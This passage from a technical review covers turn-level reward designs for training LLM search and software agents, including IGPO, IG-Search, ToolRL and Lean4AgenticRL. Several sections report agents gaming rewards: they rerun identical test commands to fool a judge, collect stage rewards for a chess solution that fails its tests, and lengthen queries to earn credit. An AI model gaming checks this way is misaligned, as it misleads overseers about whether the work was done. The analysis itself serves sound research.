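The gains add up to 2.4, the whole rise from −3.0 to −0.6. Because the scores are logarithms, a gain measures a ratio. A gain of 0.8 means the typical probability is 2.2 times what it was, whether it went from 0.05 to 0.11 or from 0.001 to 0.0022. Wang and colleagues also tried plain probabilities instead of logarithms, which lowered average F1 by about one point.

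This reward doesn't require labeled documents, and it can credit an early search for finding an intermediate fact. On the fragrance question, a passage that names Britney Spears may raise the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" even though it mentions neither place. This works only if the model has already partly learned where she was born.

One published rollout shows how rough the signal can be. The question asked for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The first search, for Augusta Marie, earned −0.39. The second found her parents and earned 0.45, and the third found her mother's birth date and earned 0.78. Wang and colleagues describe the first search as a failure that deserved its penalty, but looking up the person in the question is a sensible first step. The passage it returned gave Augusta Marie's birth and death dates, which may have lowered the probability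 of the correct date.

### Normalisation and accumulated credit

Gains and F1 scores have different scales, so IGPO normalises them separately. For each question the trainer samples 16 rollouts, pools the gains from all their search turns and normalises them as a group. It does the same with the 16 outcome rewards. It then works backwards through each rollout:

credit(t) = normalised reward(t) + γ × credit(t+1)

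With γ at 1, a turn's credit is the sum of the normalised rewards from that turn to the end. This credit replaces GRPO's advantage for every token the model wrote in the turn. A first search with a negative gain can therefore earn positive credit if good searches follow it. When every answer in a group is wrong, the outcome rewards cancel out but the gains still differ, so the model can still learn from them.

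Scoring the gold answer after each turn would take one pass through the model per turn, but IGPO does it all in a single pass. It appends one copy of the gold answer for each turn to the end of the finished rollout. An attention mask, which controls the earlier tokens that each token can draw on, limits each copy to the text up to its own turn. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is about three times as fast for a ten-turn rollout. The measured scoring time was 0.0227 seconds per training step, under 0.02 per cent of the step's duration, compared with 82.6 per cent for generating the rollouts.

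### What IGPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models in the live-web setup from Zheng and colleagues' DeepResearcher. They also trained versions with only the outcome reward, which reduces the method to ordinary GRPO, and versions with only the gains. The table gives average F1 as a percentage.

| Model and reward | Three single-hop sets | Four multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
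| 7B, outcome only | 55.6 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| 7B, gains only | 53.4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 7B, both | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 3B, outcome only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| 3B, gains only | 38.5 | 31.8 | 34.6 |
| 3B, both | 53.4 | 45.6 | 48.9 |

The runs trained only on the gains are the most informative. At both sizes they did worse than GRPO on every single-hop set and better on every multi-hop set, as one would expect if the gains mainly teach searching. Most of the difficulty in single-hop questions lies in reading the passage and giving a short answer, and without the outcome reward, nothing in IGPO's formula rewards the answer turn. Wang and colleagues also take these runs as evidence that the reward resists gaming.

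The two rewards together did far better than either alone, especially with the small model. There, rewarding the gains alone added 2.3 points, while using both rewards added 16.6. A model that finds better passages may benefit little until it also learns to answer from them. The small model's GRPO run was also unusually weak, so any addition had more room to help.

The published DeepResearcher agent, trained with the outcome reward alone, scored 53.9. This was the best outcome-only result, two points above Wang and colleagues' own GRPO run and 6.3 points below IGPO. Other outcome-only algorithms in the same set-up scored between 47.3 and 52.0. The paper also includes scores for Search-R1 and StepSearch copied from other publications, but those agents searched different sources, so the differences in score may have little to do with the reward.

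### Reasoning quality and failures

The IGPO agents' reasoning also supported their answers slightly better. In the test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the answer from the IGPO agents' reasoning 94.6 per cent of the time at three billion parameters and 92.0 per cent at seven billion, about three percentage points more often than from the GRPO agents' reasoning. The difference was largest on MuSiQue, at about six points for the smaller size and seven for the larger. Both agents had answered every question in the test correctly, so it doesn't show how either one reasons when its answer is wrong.

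Wang and colleagues cite the larger relative improvement on the three datasets they did not train on as further evidence that the model was learning a general skill. In points, the improvement was about the same, with the larger model gaining 8.6 on the four training datasets and 7.9 on the others.

IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6 per cent of test questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the vague training questions mentioned earlier. One question from HotpotQA is "Who is the author of Childhood?", and the dataset's answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent searched, found a memoir with the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, and received a reward of −0.81 for the turn, although Sarraute is also a correct answer. GRPO would have marked the answer wrong too, but IGPO also penalised the search that found it.

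The same analysis reports that IGPO did better on 48.3 per cent of questions, which is hard to reconcile with the average scores. On MuSiQue it reportedly did better on 71.2 per cent of questions and worse on 3.4 per cent, yet average F1 rose from only 25.0 to 32.7 for the larger model. Each improved question would have gained at most 0.16 on average, which is very little for answers a few words long. (For the smaller model the limit is 0.23.)

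Wang and colleagues also prove that a higher total gain lowers an upper limit on the errors that build up over the turns. The proof assumes that a turn's expected reward falls as its reasoning loses information, but that assumption is most of what the proof needed to show.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of added reward does not. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state of a task a number. For a search agent, the state is the text so far. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward for each step

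F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, the added rewards in a rollout of T steps sum to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ₀ is the same for all rollouts on a question. If Φ_T is zero for all of them, shaping changes every rollout's total by the same amount, −Φ₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same, even if the potential is a poor guide. The intermediate potentials also cancel when γ is below 1, leaving a sum of γ^T × Φ_T − Φ₀.

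*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee does not hold for episodes of finite length unless the condition on the final state is met. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the discount in the shaping formula must match the training algorithm's, and allows the potential to depend on the whole history, as it does for a language model.

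IGPO takes its score from the model being trained, so its potential changes with every update. *PGPO* (2026), a method for multi-turn agents, states the guarantee only for fixed potentials, but the paper on vision-language guidance cites a later proof by Devlin and Kudenko that covers changing ones.

### Whether IGPO meets the conditions

IGPO's raw gains are potential differences with the score as Φ, and the discounts match because γ is 1. But IGPO fails the condition on the final state, because it doesn't return the potential to zero when the agent answers. In the worked example, doing so would add 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6 on the answer turn, for a total of 0.8 − 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 3.0. An agent that answered straight after the first search would also get 0.8 + 2.2 = 3.0. IGPO gives the agent in the example 2.4 and the one that answers early 0.8, so it permanently rewards an agent for ending its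 searches with the gold answer more probable.

This may be sensible to reward, but it is a different objective. Before normalisation, a wrong answer after searches worth 2.4 earns more than a right answer from memory, which earns 1. *Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, also keeps the final potential and states that this changes the objective. Unlike the gains in IGPO, its potential, which is a score for the agent's files, can't exceed 1, so any rollout that passes the final test still earns more than any that fails.

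Normalisation moves IGPO further from the theorem. Subtracting the group mean μ from each gain makes the total for a rollout with n searches

(rise in score − n × μ) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the gains. The total now depends on how many searches the agent used. Take a toy group of two rollouts. A is the example above and ends in a right answer. B raises the score by the same 2.4 in a single search and answers wrongly. The four gains have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.99.

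| Rollout and turn | Reward | Normalised | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, search 1 | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.21 |
| A, search 2 | −0.2 | −1.41 | 0.19 |
| A, search 3 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| A, answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, search 1 | 2.4 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| B, answer | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both agents ended with the same evidence and only A answered correctly, yet A's useful first search gets negative credit and B's gets positive credit. When the average search helps, as here, each further search subtracts μ/σ from a rollout's credit, a mild penalty for long searching. When the average search lowers the score, the penalty becomes a bonus, so even a search that changes nothing gets positive credit. In groups of 16 the distortion is usually smaller, but it remains.

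Wang and colleagues don't claim that IGPO leaves the best policy unchanged, and their results suggest that it didn't need to. Under GRPO, a strictly invariant reward would have no effect if it were added to the rollout's total, because it would add the same constant to every total in a group and leave the advantages the same. Shaping can help only if the credit differs from turn to turn.

PPO gives different credit to different turns, but a perfect critic would cancel the effect of shaping, just as it would cancel the difference between merged and per-turn rewards. Shaping helps while the critic is still inaccurate because it supplies part of the forecast that the critic would otherwise have to learn.

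The theorem also does not guarantee anything about how training proceeds. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), PPO learned to play a trading game with a known exact solution, and the potential was the exact value of each state. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of five pairs of runs.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes how shaping can mislead PPO in grid navigation. Because the potentials are negative and γ is 0.99, an agent that stands still earns a small positive reward at every step, and this reward grows with the agent's distance from the goal. These rewards cancel over a whole episode, but PPO learns from the rewards of individual steps and from sums over a few steps.

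Log-probabilities are also negative, so with γ = 0.99, a search that left the score at −3.0 would earn 0.99 × (−3.0) + 3.0 = 0.03. This reward would be larger if the model gave the correct answer a lower probability. IGPO avoids this by setting γ to 1.

### TIPS

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) also rewards each segment of reasoning plus a tool call by how much it raises the likelihood of the correct answer, but a teacher model computes that likelihood instead of the agent. Xie and colleagues present the reward as potential-based and therefore policy-invariant, so that it guides the agent at every turn without changing its objective.

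Using a teacher to compute the potential is easier to justify. If the teacher's weights stay fixed, even the classical form of the theorem applies, and the agent can't raise its reward merely by becoming more confident in general. But a search is rewarded for how much it helps the teacher, not the agent. Suppose the agent must identify Britney Spears and then find her birthplace, which the teacher can already recall. A passage naming her would sharply raise the teacher's score, although the agent would still need a second search. Conversely, if the teacher can already answer the whole question, a passage adds little to its score, however much the agent needed it.

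With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Xie and colleagues report average exact match 11.8 per cent higher than PPO's and F1 13.6 per cent higher across seven question-answering benchmarks. These gains are relative, so an exact match of 0.40 would rise to about 0.45. They also report more stable training, which is where shaping should help most if PPO's critic is the weak point. The gain over PPO does not by itself test the theorem, because a reward that changed the objective in a useful direction could produce the same improvement.

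### InfoReasoner

IGPO scores one wording of the answer, so a passage that makes the model more likely to say "Albert Einstein" may not raise the score of "Einstein" by as much. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, deal with this by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Their system, InfoReasoner, computes the reward for a search as follows:

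1. The model writes 12 answers from the question alone and 12 more with the retrieved passages added.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group that matches the gold answer, once for each set of 12.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the sum with the passages minus the logarithm of the sum without them.

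These rewards always use the question without evidence as the baseline, rather than the previous turn, so they do not telescope. Hu and colleagues prove a telescoping result for a different quantity, the fall in the model's uncertainty over all possible answers. They chose not to train on it because uncertainty also falls when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

InfoReasoner also gives every search in a rollout the same advantage, whether the search was good or bad. The trainer averages the search rewards, multiplies the average by 0.6 and adds it to the rollout's exact-match reward, and GRPO uses the total as usual.

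An analysis by Hu and colleagues shows why dividing credit between searches is difficult. A question asked where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One passage named the band, Buzzcocks, and another said that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Together, the passages raised the probability of the right answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. No fixed rule can determine which search deserves the extra increase. InfoReasoner leaves it out when it compares each search with having no evidence, while IGPO gives it to whichever search came last.

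InfoReasoner averaged 0.346 exact match over the seven test sets at three billion parameters and 0.391 at seven billion. The best Search-R1 models in the same table scored 0.301 and 0.337. But Jin and colleagues reported 0.431 for their seven-billion-parameter base model, while Hu and colleagues' table lists the same model at 0.320. The test conditions must differ a good deal, so only comparisons within the table mean much.

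Without the search reward, the small model averaged 0.299. As the reward's weight rose from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2, its averages were 0.327, 0.315, 0.346, 0.304 and 0.320. Hu and colleagues conclude that 0.6 is the right balance and that more is harmful. Every positive weight beat zero, but the scores go up and down, which looks more like a modest benefit with a few points of noise.

### IG-Search

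Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *IG-Search* that IGPO's gain mixes the effects of the model's reasoning, its query and the passages it got back. They isolate the effect of the search by changing only the passages. The program scores the gold answer once with the passages the search returned and three times with passages from searches for other questions in the same training batch. The gain is the first score minus the average of the other three.

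The credit then goes only to the tokens of the query:

query-token advantage = rollout's GRPO advantage + 0.3 × adjusted gain / number of tokens in the query

All other tokens keep the ordinary advantage. The raw gains are noisy, so they need adjusting. Gains between −0.5 and 0.5 count as zero. The program multiplies the remaining negative gains by 0.1, since full penalties taught the model to stop searching. It compresses gains above 3 and divides the result by query length, because the model otherwise wrote needlessly long queries, which earned more credit.

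Liang and colleagues explain the dead zone around zero with a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The agent searched for exactly that and retrieved a passage that gave the right year, 1889. But the passage also mentioned 1887, when construction began, and the model was more confident in 1889 when given irrelevant passages, so the raw gain for a good query was −0.24.

Most of IG-Search's ablations removed or changed one part at a time. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B.

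| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| No gain reward | 0.403 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |
| No division by query length | 0.408 |
| No dead zone | 0.416 |
| No compression of large gains | 0.420 |
| Gain added to every token | 0.413 |
| No passages in place of random ones | 0.403 |

The gain reward adds 2.7 points, but either of two design choices can eliminate that benefit. With full penalties, the agent did worse than with no gain reward. Comparing real passages with an empty space brought no improvement, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the difference in length between the two texts.

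Without the gains, the reward is that of AutoRefine, an earlier agent that summarises the evidence after each search. That reward already gives credit for a summary that contains the gold answer, so the 2.7 points are an improvement over an agent trained with a retrieval reward. Liang and colleagues trained both agents with three random seeds and found a significant difference. Few papers on turn rewards report this check. The instruction-tuned seven-billion-parameter version averaged 0.479, against 0.455 for the base version of AutoRefine.

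The agent also searched more selectively, averaging 1.3 searches on single-hop questions and 2.4 on multi-hop ones, compared with AutoRefine's 2.0 and 2.3. The measured gains fit this pattern. On single-hop questions the average gain was 1.18 from the first search and 0.24 from the second, while on multi-hop questions it was 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31 from the first three.

Computing the gains made each training step about 6.4 per cent longer, a modest overhead but far larger than IGPO's. The gains give the model a signal from groups in which every answer scores zero. Such groups made up about 58 per cent of the batch at the start of training and 10 per cent at the end. The final share is much lower than in the runs of Ma and colleagues, perhaps partly because AutoRefine's F1 reward gives partial credit to answers that exact match would reject.

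### Using the gain to choose what to explore

A trainer can also use this measure to decide which partial rollouts to continue, rather than as a reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, build a tree of partial rollouts for each question. They continue a rollout more often if the gold answer is more probable after the latest search and if that search raised its probability more. Nearly all finished rollouts then get an ordinary GRPO advantage from the final answer. The exceptions are branches that end before answering, which get their accumulated gain as the reward.

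Zhang and colleagues chose this signal after observing an IGPO run in which rollouts that ended in a correct answer had accumulated much larger gains than those that failed. This is some evidence that the gain tracks progress, although a model that assigns the correct answer a higher probability would be expected to give it more often. Their method beat the strongest baseline by 2.9 per cent with the small model and 1.8 per cent with the larger one.

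### Dependence on a gold answer

All these methods need a known answer during training, which Wang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both list as a limitation. Outcome-only training needs one too, so for short factual questions this is not an additional requirement. But a final check can compare answers loosely, through word overlap or a judge model, whereas the gain in IGPO and IG-Search depends on the exact text of the reference answer.

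Rewarding the rise in log-probability makes the size of the reward depend on the kind of answer. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 when shown irrelevant passages, even perfect evidence can raise the log-probability by only 0.69. IG-Search gives no reward for small changes, so the search would have to raise the probability above 0.82 to earn anything. A person's name that starts at a probability of 0.001 leaves room for a much larger rise in log-probability.

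Longer answers cause a different problem, because the earlier words make later ones easier to predict. When the program scores "Mississippi" in "McComb, Mississippi", the model has already read "McComb", so "Mississippi" is easy to predict whether or not the search found anything. In a paragraph-length answer, most tokens would be easy in this way or would reflect one writer's choice of words, so their average would probably be a poor measure of the evidence. Liang and colleagues haven't tested their settings on long answers. InfoReasoner groups answers by meaning, which should cope better with different wordings, but two paragraphs seldom imply each other completely.

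Hu and colleagues' uncertainty measure needs no gold answer, but it has the drawback they identified. Liang and colleagues suggest replacing the gold answer with the one that most rollouts in the group gave. That could work on questions the model usually gets right. But the groups that most need a turn reward are those where every rollout is wrong. The majority answer is then wrong too, so the reward would favour searches that made a wrong answer more probable.

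## Turn rewards for tool calls and code execution

A search engine returns passages for almost any query, so a trainer needs some standard, such as the gold answer, to tell a good search from a bad one. Other tools give more feedback. An API, through which one program uses another, rejects malformed requests. A shell reports whether each typed command succeeded. A code interpreter returns a result or an error, and many software projects come with tests. But a call can run without error and still be useless, as when an agent lists the wrong directory.

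Most of the recent experiments train software-engineering agents, which fix a reported bug by reading files, editing them and running commands. The outcome reward is usually 1 if the project's tests pass at the end and 0 if not. The standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 human-checked issues from 12 Python projects.

### Whether the call ran

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in dates.py. It tries to open date.py and gets an error, opens the project's README, and then opens dates.py. A reward for successful execution gives no points for the first call and one point for each of the other two, even though the README didn't help. An agent could keep collecting points by reopening the README.

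Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, object that such rewards measure whether an agent follows the tool's rules, not whether it makes progress on the task. They retrained one such system, G-RA, which rewards well-formed calls and preferred tools only if the final reward passes a threshold. It solved 57.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2 per cent for GRPO with the outcome reward. Their GRPO baseline already penalised malformed output, which left little for G-RA's additional rules to improve.

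### Matching a reference call

If the training data include a correct call for each turn, a program can compare the agent's call with it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit for partial matches:

match = overlap of tool names + overlap of parameter names + number of correct values

reward = 6 × match / highest possible match − 3, plus 1 for correct format

Each overlap is the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names. In this invented example, a user wants the weather in Paris in Celsius, and the reference call passes the weather tool the city "Paris" and the unit "celsius". The highest possible match score is 4.

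| Agent's call | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Match | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unit is "fahrenheit" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Parameter is "units" instead of "unit" | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.5 |

The third call would probably fail when run, and the second would work. An agent that asked for Fahrenheit and converted the result would serve the user just as well but still lose points, because the program compares the call only with the reference.

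Qian and colleagues used turn-decomposed training, so no reward depends on whether the whole task succeeded. They trained four small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to imitate the 4,000 examples | ToolRL | ToolRL, multi-turn tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
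| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 1.4 |

The agents learned to write single calls, but all except the largest still finished almost no multi-turn tasks. The skill carried over better to Bamboogle with a web search tool, where only the final answer counts. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 60.0 per cent for the Qwen 3B model, and from 69.6 to 72.0 per cent for the 7B model, a gain of three correct answers out of 125.

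Qian and colleagues also tried giving credit only when the whole set of calls matched exactly. Accuracy on the leaderboard fell from 46.2 to 36.7 per cent for the smallest model, from 53.0 to 51.4 for the Qwen 3B model and from 44.1 to 36.0 for Llama. The smallest model lost accuracy mainly because it stopped recognising when none of the available tools was relevant. This is evidence for partial credit within a turn, but all the versions rewarded turns, so the experiment didn't compare turn rewards with an outcome reward.

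Exact matching is nonetheless common. *SpaceTools* (2025), which trains models for spatial reasoning, uses it for a comparison agent, with reference calls taken from Claude's attempts. The tool never runs during training, which saves compute, but the agent never sees the results of its own mistakes. *MATCH* (2026) lists other variants, including one that changes the strictness of the match during training and another that penalizes extra calls.

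### Test results after an edit

Tests don't require the agent to follow a reference solution. Cui and colleagues run the project's tests after every edit and reward the change in the results. Let p be the share of the tests for the bug that now pass, and b the share of previously passing tests that the agent has broken:

test score = p − 0.1 (if any test is broken) − 0.5 × b

They add a file score for finding the relevant files, and identify those files from the dataset's annotations or the reference fix. A file counts 0.2 once its name appears in search results and 1 once the agent has read it. The turn reward is the change in a potential equal to 0.05 × file score + 0.2 × test score.

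Suppose the bug has four failing tests and one relevant file, and 200 other tests pass at the start. The first edit fixes two of the four failing tests but breaks ten others. The second edit makes all 204 tests pass.

| Turn | File score | Test score | Potential | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agent reads the file | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| First edit | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
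| Second edit | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The agent gets no reward for reading the file again. If it breaks code in order to repair it, the penalty for the first edit cancels the reward for the second. Each turn also gets a fifth of the rewards that follow it, discounted by 0.9 per turn. This raises the reward for the opening search, which the edits depended on, from 0.01 to 0.048.

The trainer adds this credit to the rollout's advantage, which is its outcome reward minus the average of the other rollouts' rewards. It doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the small weights stay small. Cui and colleagues found that raising them too far lowered performance. They also discard bug-fixing groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and try those tasks again later, so their turn rewards never help the model learn from an all-wrong group, as TSPO's were mainly meant to do.

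Running tests this often added an average wait of only 2.1 seconds per rollout, although the average test run took 7.3 seconds. The program replays the edits in a second copy of the project and tests them there while the agent keeps working. When the agent had to write a whole project from scratch, each test run took about five minutes, and the trainer needed four extra copies running in parallel.

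A test-based reward is only as good as the tests. According to Chen and colleagues, a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked solutions. A weak test that accepts a bad fix at the end will also reward the edit that introduced the fix.

### Rubrics for the sequence of work

A trainer can also score how the agent goes about the task. *SWE-TRACE* (Cui et al., 2026) does this with a rubric, a checklist written for the particular issue. One model writes the rubric, and another, trained on the preferences of judge models, scores the agent's work against it. The trainer combines this score with the test result.

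For the bug in dates.py, a rubric might require the agent to reproduce the failure, find the faulty function, and run the related tests after the edit. An agent that opened dates.py, saw the mistake and corrected it at once would get no credit for the first and last items, even if its fix was perfect. The rubric can also give credit for a careful diagnosis in a rollout whose fix failed, while a reward based on test results would give none if no failing test had started to pass.

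One safeguard is to keep such scores small. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) limits its additional score so that a rollout that fails the tests always earns less than one that passes, even if the agent worked in an approved way.

### Lean4AgenticRL

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) combines tests, a judge model and fixed rules. It uses Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program can check mathematical proofs, to describe what an agent should have achieved at each stage of its work.

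The agent first explores the task and writes a plan, then carries the plan out. For a software bug, the usual stages are exploring the code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, checking the fix and submitting it. A large language model translates the plan into Lean, with conditions that must hold when the agent enters and leaves each stage. A model then assigns every step of the rollout to a stage. The trainer gives rewards at three levels:

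- an outcome reward of 1 if the final tests pass and −1 if they fail;
- a stage reward of 1 if the stage's exit conditions hold and −1 if they don't;
- a step penalty of −1 if a single step breaks one of six rules, and 0 otherwise.

#### What Lean checks

The conditions consist of predicates, statements about the rollout that are either true or false. Lean or Python code evaluates those that can be checked directly against the record. A judge model decides those that need interpretation, such as whether the code the agent read supports its diagnosis or whether an edit addresses the cause of the bug. The judge must cite evidence from the rollout, and the agent's claim that tests passed doesn't count as evidence that they ran.

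Lean then combines these verdicts into a verdict on the stage, and can guarantee that the combination is correct. Wang, Friedland and colleagues acknowledge that this formal guarantee does not cover translating the plan, dividing the rollout into stages or judging the predicates.

To estimate error rates, the researchers had Claude Code, running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, review 1,200 training rollouts. It found errors in 8.0 per cent of the predicates attached to stages, 6.2 per cent of the assignments of steps to stages and 4.8 per cent of the stage rewards. The researchers rechecked 180 of its decisions and rejected one. The most common cause of a wrong stage reward was that the judge could see only part of a long rollout.

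#### How the levels combine

The stage reward has a weight of 0.5 if the tests pass and 0.2 if they fail. A step that breaks a rule gets −1, unless its reward was already lower.

| Final tests | Exit conditions | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Hold | 1.5 | −1 |
| Pass | Don't hold | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fail | Hold | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fail | Don't hold | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The trainer uses these values only in groups where no rollout passed or at least 75 per cent did, because the outcome reward gives a less stable signal there. In all other groups, every step gets the outcome reward.

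GRPO normally compares whole rollouts. Here the trainer compares steps from the same kind of stage, so it compares edits with other edits, not with file searches. In an all-wrong group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the stage reward's low weight, just as it cancelled α in TSPO. But the step penalty is weakest in such a group, and it makes no difference in a stage that had already failed (last row of the table).

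#### The repeated-command trick

The judge turned out to be easy to fool. One predicate requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything. The six rules penalise:

- running the same command a third time in a row;
- running commands that do nothing, such as a pause;
- printing fixed text in the shell;
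- running a script that only prints fixed text;
- taking a step, other than the last, without using a tool;
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed since.

Code checks all six rules. They carry no positive reward, so the agent can't earn anything by following them ostentatiously.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues repeated a 30-step training run without the penalty. The agent trained without it scored 49.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.0 per cent with it and 44.0 per cent for the untrained model, so the stage rewards were useful even without the penalty. This agent repeated commands 66.8 per cent more often than the untrained model, while the full method almost eliminated repeated commands. It also made 18.7 per cent more tool calls in total than the agent trained with the penalty.

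The rules still leave some ways to satisfy the judge without solving the task. In one published example, the agent had to write text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every legal next position. At training step 80, its solution passed only two of the four final tests, but five of its six stages earned the full reward, including the final check. The solution allowed castling out of check, which is illegal, and the agent's own plan had not required a test for this. A vague plan is easier to fulfil, so the trainer gives the planning phase only the outcome reward, which limits the incentive to write one.

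#### Results

The table gives scores before and after the full training, as percentages. TerminalBench tests general work at the command line.

| Starting model | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.0 | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 44.0 → 64.2 | 19.3 → 32.8 | 16.1 → 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 83.0 → 84.2 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 69.6 → 77.3 |

TMax-9B, the strongest competing model of the smaller model's size, scored 53.5, 27.2 and 27.6. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the starting models had none of this training and TMax-9B was trained with a different recipe.

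The researchers trained the 9B model on software tasks for 30 steps, once with their method and once with GRPO on the outcome reward alone. GRPO improved for 15 steps but was back near its starting level by step 20, while their method climbed steadily to 56.0. On terminal tasks, GRPO improved slowly and unevenly over 80 steps and stayed behind their method. Part of the difference may come from comparing steps by stage, which could steady training under any reward. The ablations removed only the plan (from the untrained model) and the step penalty, so they don't separate this effect from that of the stage rewards.

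### Comparisons with outcome-only training

Another benefit of code over the web is that a program can restore a project to an earlier state and run it again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this to measure what a turn contributed. They choose up to four turns in a rollout, preferring edits and points where the model was uncertain. At each one, the program restores the project, makes the agent take a different action and lets it continue to the end. The turn's advantage is the actual result minus the alternative result. An edit gets 1 if the agent succeeded with it and failed without it, and 0 if the agent succeeded both ways. This is still an outcome reward, but it is credited to particular turns.

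The table gives percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved after training.

| Added signal | Model size | Turn limit | Outcome only | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and file scores (Cui and colleagues) | 9B | 200 | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| *SWE-TRACE* rubric, retrained by Cui and colleagues | 9B | 200 | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| *SWE-TRACE* rubric, retrained by Li, Wang and colleagues | 14B | 50 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
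| Replay (Li, Wang and colleagues) | 14B | 50 | 36.4 | 41.7 |

The first row compares the full method with the same method minus its test and file scores, so it is the cleanest of Cui and colleagues' comparisons. Removing only the test score gave 60.7, and removing only the file score gave 62.0. The step rewards also limited how many turns the agent took. The untrained model took about 80 turns per issue, compared with 116 after outcome-only training and 82 after training with the full method.

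Two groups independently found that the rubric improved scores by two to three points, which makes the result somewhat more credible. Replay gained more, but its training took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for GRPO and 233 for the rubric. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained GRPO for as long as replay, it reached only 36.7, so the extra computing time doesn't explain replay's gain.

Cui and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on whole projects, with a limit of 500 turns. On the benchmarks NL2Repo-Bench and Doc2Repo, it scored 33.1 against 28.0 with GRPO, and 54.7 against 51.3 with GRPO, respectively.

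This evidence is weaker than the evidence for search, where researchers share test sets and a common baseline, Search-R1. Here, each group built its own baselines. Cui and colleagues tested checkpoints every five steps and report one score per method, from the best checkpoint. Li, Wang and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and the spread was under one point. Scores also depend heavily on the software that connects the model to its tools. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.6 with Cui and colleagues' tools and 44.0 with those of Wang, Friedland and colleagues, a difference larger than any gain in the table.

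Outcome-only training has also worked at a larger scale than in these comparisons. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, which achieved leading open-source results with task completion as its only reward, and Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba trained in 20,000 environments at once. Wang, Friedland and colleagues, however, applied their method to a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters, and its TerminalBench 2.1 score rose from 67.3 to 72.9 per cent in 40 steps. They report no outcome-only run for that model, so it is unclear how much of the rise depended on the stage and step rewards.

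## Keeping the outcome reward and dividing its credit

Several groups have applied the idea behind counterfactual replay to search, games and simulated shopping, mostly without rerunning anything. They keep the outcome reward and replace GRPO's single advantage per rollout with one that varies by turn or token.

### GiGPO

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early method, GiGPO, which relies on rollouts of the same task passing through the same state. After a group of rollouts finishes, the training program looks for steps where the environment showed the agents identical text and compares what followed. GiGPO finds these comparisons in the rollouts that GRPO samples anyway, whereas SLATE samples several next steps from one point to get them.

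For each step, the program discounts the final reward by the number of steps left and normalises the result among the matching steps:

step return = final reward × γ^(steps left)

step advantage = (step return − mean of the matching steps) / their standard deviation

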